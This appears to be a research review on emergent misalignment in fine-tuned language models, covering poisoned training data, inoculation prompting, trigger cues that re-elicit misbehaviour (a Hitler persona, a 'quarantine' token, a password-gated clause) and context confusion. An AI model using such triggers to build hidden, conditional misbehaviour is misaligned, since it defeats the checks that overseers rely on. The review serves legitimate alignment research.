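When 20% of the recipes in its fine-tuning data were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts saying the user was bored on a fishing trip, and to none saying the user was bored on a road trip. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", compared with 0% when that phrase was left out. GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to such prompts, since it gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

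These results support the contrast explanation, but they are weaker evidence for surface distance as a predictor than the coding results are. Script, layout and tokens per word can't distinguish a fishing trip from a road trip. Token overlap might pick up the word "fish", but a recipe for baked cod shares little vocabulary with a question about the maritime industry. To link the two, the model has to use the fact that cod come from the sea. A developer could still have guessed this cue by reading the training data, without looking inside the model.

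### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to every training example and leaves it out when the model is in use. This is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with the request instead of adopting it generally. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, reports that a prompt mentioning malice almost eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code, but that telling the trained model "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

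Dubiński and colleagues found that even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" triggered misalignment in GPT-4.1 after this training. This prompt begins like the inoculation prompt but contains no harmful request. It did not trigger misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

Another experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, and 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question included the formatting instruction from those 90 examples. The inoculation prompt used in training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt at test time, seven of ten inoculated models gave the name at most 1% of the time, but adding the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also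 triggered the persona, as did some unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the original.

The evidence that wording matters more than meaning here is mixed, although the effect looks strong. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 90% in some inoculated models and left others at 0%. It also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, so its resemblance to the inoculation prompt can't fully explain the effect.

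A second inoculation prompt gave nearly the opposite pattern. It told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" left the prompt almost unchanged but produced no Hitler answers. A paraphrase about "a notable figure from the 20th century" shared fewer words with the original but produced many. Token overlap with the original would have ranked these prompts in the wrong order.

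### Comparing text with activations

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested how well two kinds of similarity predict which prompts bring a behaviour back. They trained Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tried 18 system prompts. In a second experiment, they used the prompt "You always capitalize your responses" while training the models to answer in capital letters, then tried 20 system prompts.

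They measured each system prompt's similarity to the inoculation prompt using a separate text-embedding model. They also measured how close the fine-tuned model's activations with that prompt were to its average activations on the training examples. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with how often the behaviour returned.

| Behaviour | Model size | Text similarity | Activation similarity |
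|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Capital letters | 7B | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Capital letters | 14B | −0.19 | 0.92 |

Text similarity predicted misalignment fairly well but was useless for predicting when a model would write in capital letters. One likely reason is that "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the training prompt much more than "Write like a royal herald" does, although heralds' proclamations are more likely to be in capitals. Embedding similarity also reflects meaning, so it isn't a pure measure of surface form. Simpler measures based on shared tokens or strings correlated only moderately with the behaviour.

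The activations are a better predictor, but they come from the model after fine-tuning, so they can't be used to forecast the result of a training run. Some of the system prompts, such as "You give bad advice", are also direct requests for the behaviour, which makes it easier to predict with either measure.

### Changing what the cue separates

If contrast determines which cues work, changing the contrast should change which cues work, even when the training answers stay the same. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this directly. It used six pairs of traits, one wanted and one unwanted, such as speaking French and writing in capitals. In the training data, 95% of examples showed both traits and 5% showed only the wanted one.

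Ordinary inoculation gives every training example the same system prompt requesting the unwanted trait, so the data never pair a different prompt with good behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead gave the clean examples other prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. On average, the unwanted trait then appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it. Using one neutral prompt for all the clean examples helped less than using a variety, and it made one trait, a poetic style, appear more often than ordinary inoculation did.

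The improvement remained when both methods repeated the clean examples more often, so the extra exposure doesn't explain it. Replacing clean answers with bad ones under the neutral prompts weakened the effect considerably. Putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt made little difference to the model's behaviour under other prompts. The contrast explanation would suggest this result, because those answers don't teach the model to behave badly in ordinary contexts.

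In another experiment, the inoculation prompt included a clause restricting it to cases where a certain password was present. In the training data, bad answers came with the correct password, and some clean answers came with incorrect ones. After training, the correct password produced much more of the unwanted behaviour than any of 12 incorrect or altered passwords. These prompts are almost identical on any measure of surface distance. The training data had made one small difference between them important, and a general measure of distance between texts can't predict that.

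Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the inoculation prompt with an adapter. They trained this adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, kept it fixed while a second adapter learned the task, and then discarded the first. After ordinary inoculation prompting, negated prompts and prompts with similar structure or shared keywords acted as triggers. The basic adapter method left fewer and much weaker triggers, as one would expect if the text of the inoculation prompt had become a cue. However, versions that learned when to apply the adapters left more triggers than the basic one.

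### Cues without harmless examples

A surface cue can switch a learned behaviour on even without a contrast in the training data. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on harmful medical advice. Each request included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of test questions with this instruction and 0.0–1.0% without it. Adding harmless medical examples hardly changed either range.

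The linear model can produce this result if the cue is a strong enough feature. Suppose a harmful example has a value of 3 for the shared feature and 8 for the tag instruction. Training until the output on that example rises by 1 then raises the output on an untagged question by only 9/73, or about 0.12. But we can't tell from the instruction's text that its value should be 8, so this explains the result only after the fact.

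Saxena concludes that the models respond to the cue's meaning rather than its wording, but the experiments don't separate the two well. Two rewordings of the tag instruction cut misalignment in the Qwen model from 21.8% to about 10% or 11%, and both still named the tags. In another test, every variation of the cue "it looks like a duck" also ended in "duck".

Results in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a distinctive cue is not always enough to make a learned behaviour depend on it. One comparison model learned to give risky advice from examples that all had a system prompt saying it was in a special mode. Without that prompt, it was about as misaligned as a model trained with no system prompt. Saxena's cue may have been more effective because it also changed the form of the answers, which had to appear inside tags, but no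 one has tested that explanation.

### Styles that spread while misalignment is held back

O'Brien and colleagues mainly wanted to create a cue with no previous meaning. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary. Before the model's chat training, they trained it on documents in which AI systems behave badly in a "quarantine" context marked by the token and behave well outside that context. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with system prompts that placed it in the quarantine context. In four versions of the data, the answers were also written in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse.

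Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for the model that had the same system prompts but no special documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The writing styles still spread beyond the quarantine context to different degrees. Ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well overall, so the new token had no clear practical advantage.

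The style and the bad advice appeared in the same answers, to the same prompts, with the same cue. Both were therefore the same surface distance from any test prompt, but they spread differently. This is evidence against the third premise of the surface-similarity hypothesis, that spread falls with distance in the same way for every behaviour. The contrast explanation is also incomplete, because nothing in the fine-tuning data separated the style from the harm. The model seems to have learned from the earlier documents that only the harm belonged to the quarantine context.

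The new token didn't prevent other cues from triggering misalignment. The table shows misalignment when the system prompt was "You are an AI assistant in X mode", with different words in place of X.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts contains the token. All three share the sentence pattern of some training prompts, and each uses a word related in meaning to the quarantine context. A prompt with an unrelated word, such as "kitchen mode", would help separate the effect of sentence pattern from the effect of meaning, but this comparison didn't include one.

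O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward risky advice and precise formatting together. Adding new formatting instructions to test questions then increased misalignment even without the token, which suggests that formatting can act as a cue by itself. With inoculation prompting, the same instructions had little effect. The researchers suggest that the inoculation prompt had already become the cue for misbehaviour, so the format became a weaker cue.

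### Harmless data that misleads in another context

Training a model on harmless examples can teach it behaviour that is harmful elsewhere. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 acceptable answers in each of three areas. They then asked questions that resembled the training questions in wording and structure but called for a different answer. For example, advice to preserve data is good when it concerns research data, but wrong when it means keeping a mobile app's sensitive user data without permission.

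| Training data | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | User privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. Unlike emergent misalignment, it stayed mostly within the matching area, and general tests of alignment barely detected it. This supports the second premise better than most results do, because training affected similar-looking questions much more than others.

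Wording explains only part of the effect. Paraphrasing the privacy questions to share as few words as possible with the originals reduced misalignment in all four models but left it well above its starting level. Keeping the words that most encouraged the trained response generally preserved more of the effect. The training and test questions already produced similar activations before fine-tuning. Reducing this similarity during training lowered misalignment in most cases, so the similarity seems to be part of the cause.

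The contrast explanation predicts that general safety data won't help much, because it doesn't teach the model to distinguish research data from user data. Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples, and misalignment on the privacy questions stayed high. Adding just 50 good answers to privacy questions returned misalignment to about its original level. The second result is less informative, since almost any theory predicts that training on the right answers to such questions will help.

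### Results that contrast doesn't predict

Some results don't fit this account. In the mixtures of insecure code and chat, the average rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt rose as the share of insecure code increased, but the rates on some questions, including one asking GPT-4o what it would wish for, peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the difference between peak and trough was too large to be noise. The linear model's prediction is the same at every share, and a simple dilution effect would give a steady rise.

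The source of the training answers also matters. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When later tested with that prompt, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the standard questions if it had written the training answers itself, and to 21.6% if another model, Qwen3 32B, had written them. For Qwen3 32B, training on its own answers or GPT-4.1's made almost no difference (12.0% and 12.1%). The training questions, the inoculation prompt and the test questions were the same throughout, so no distance between prompts could have predicted these differences.
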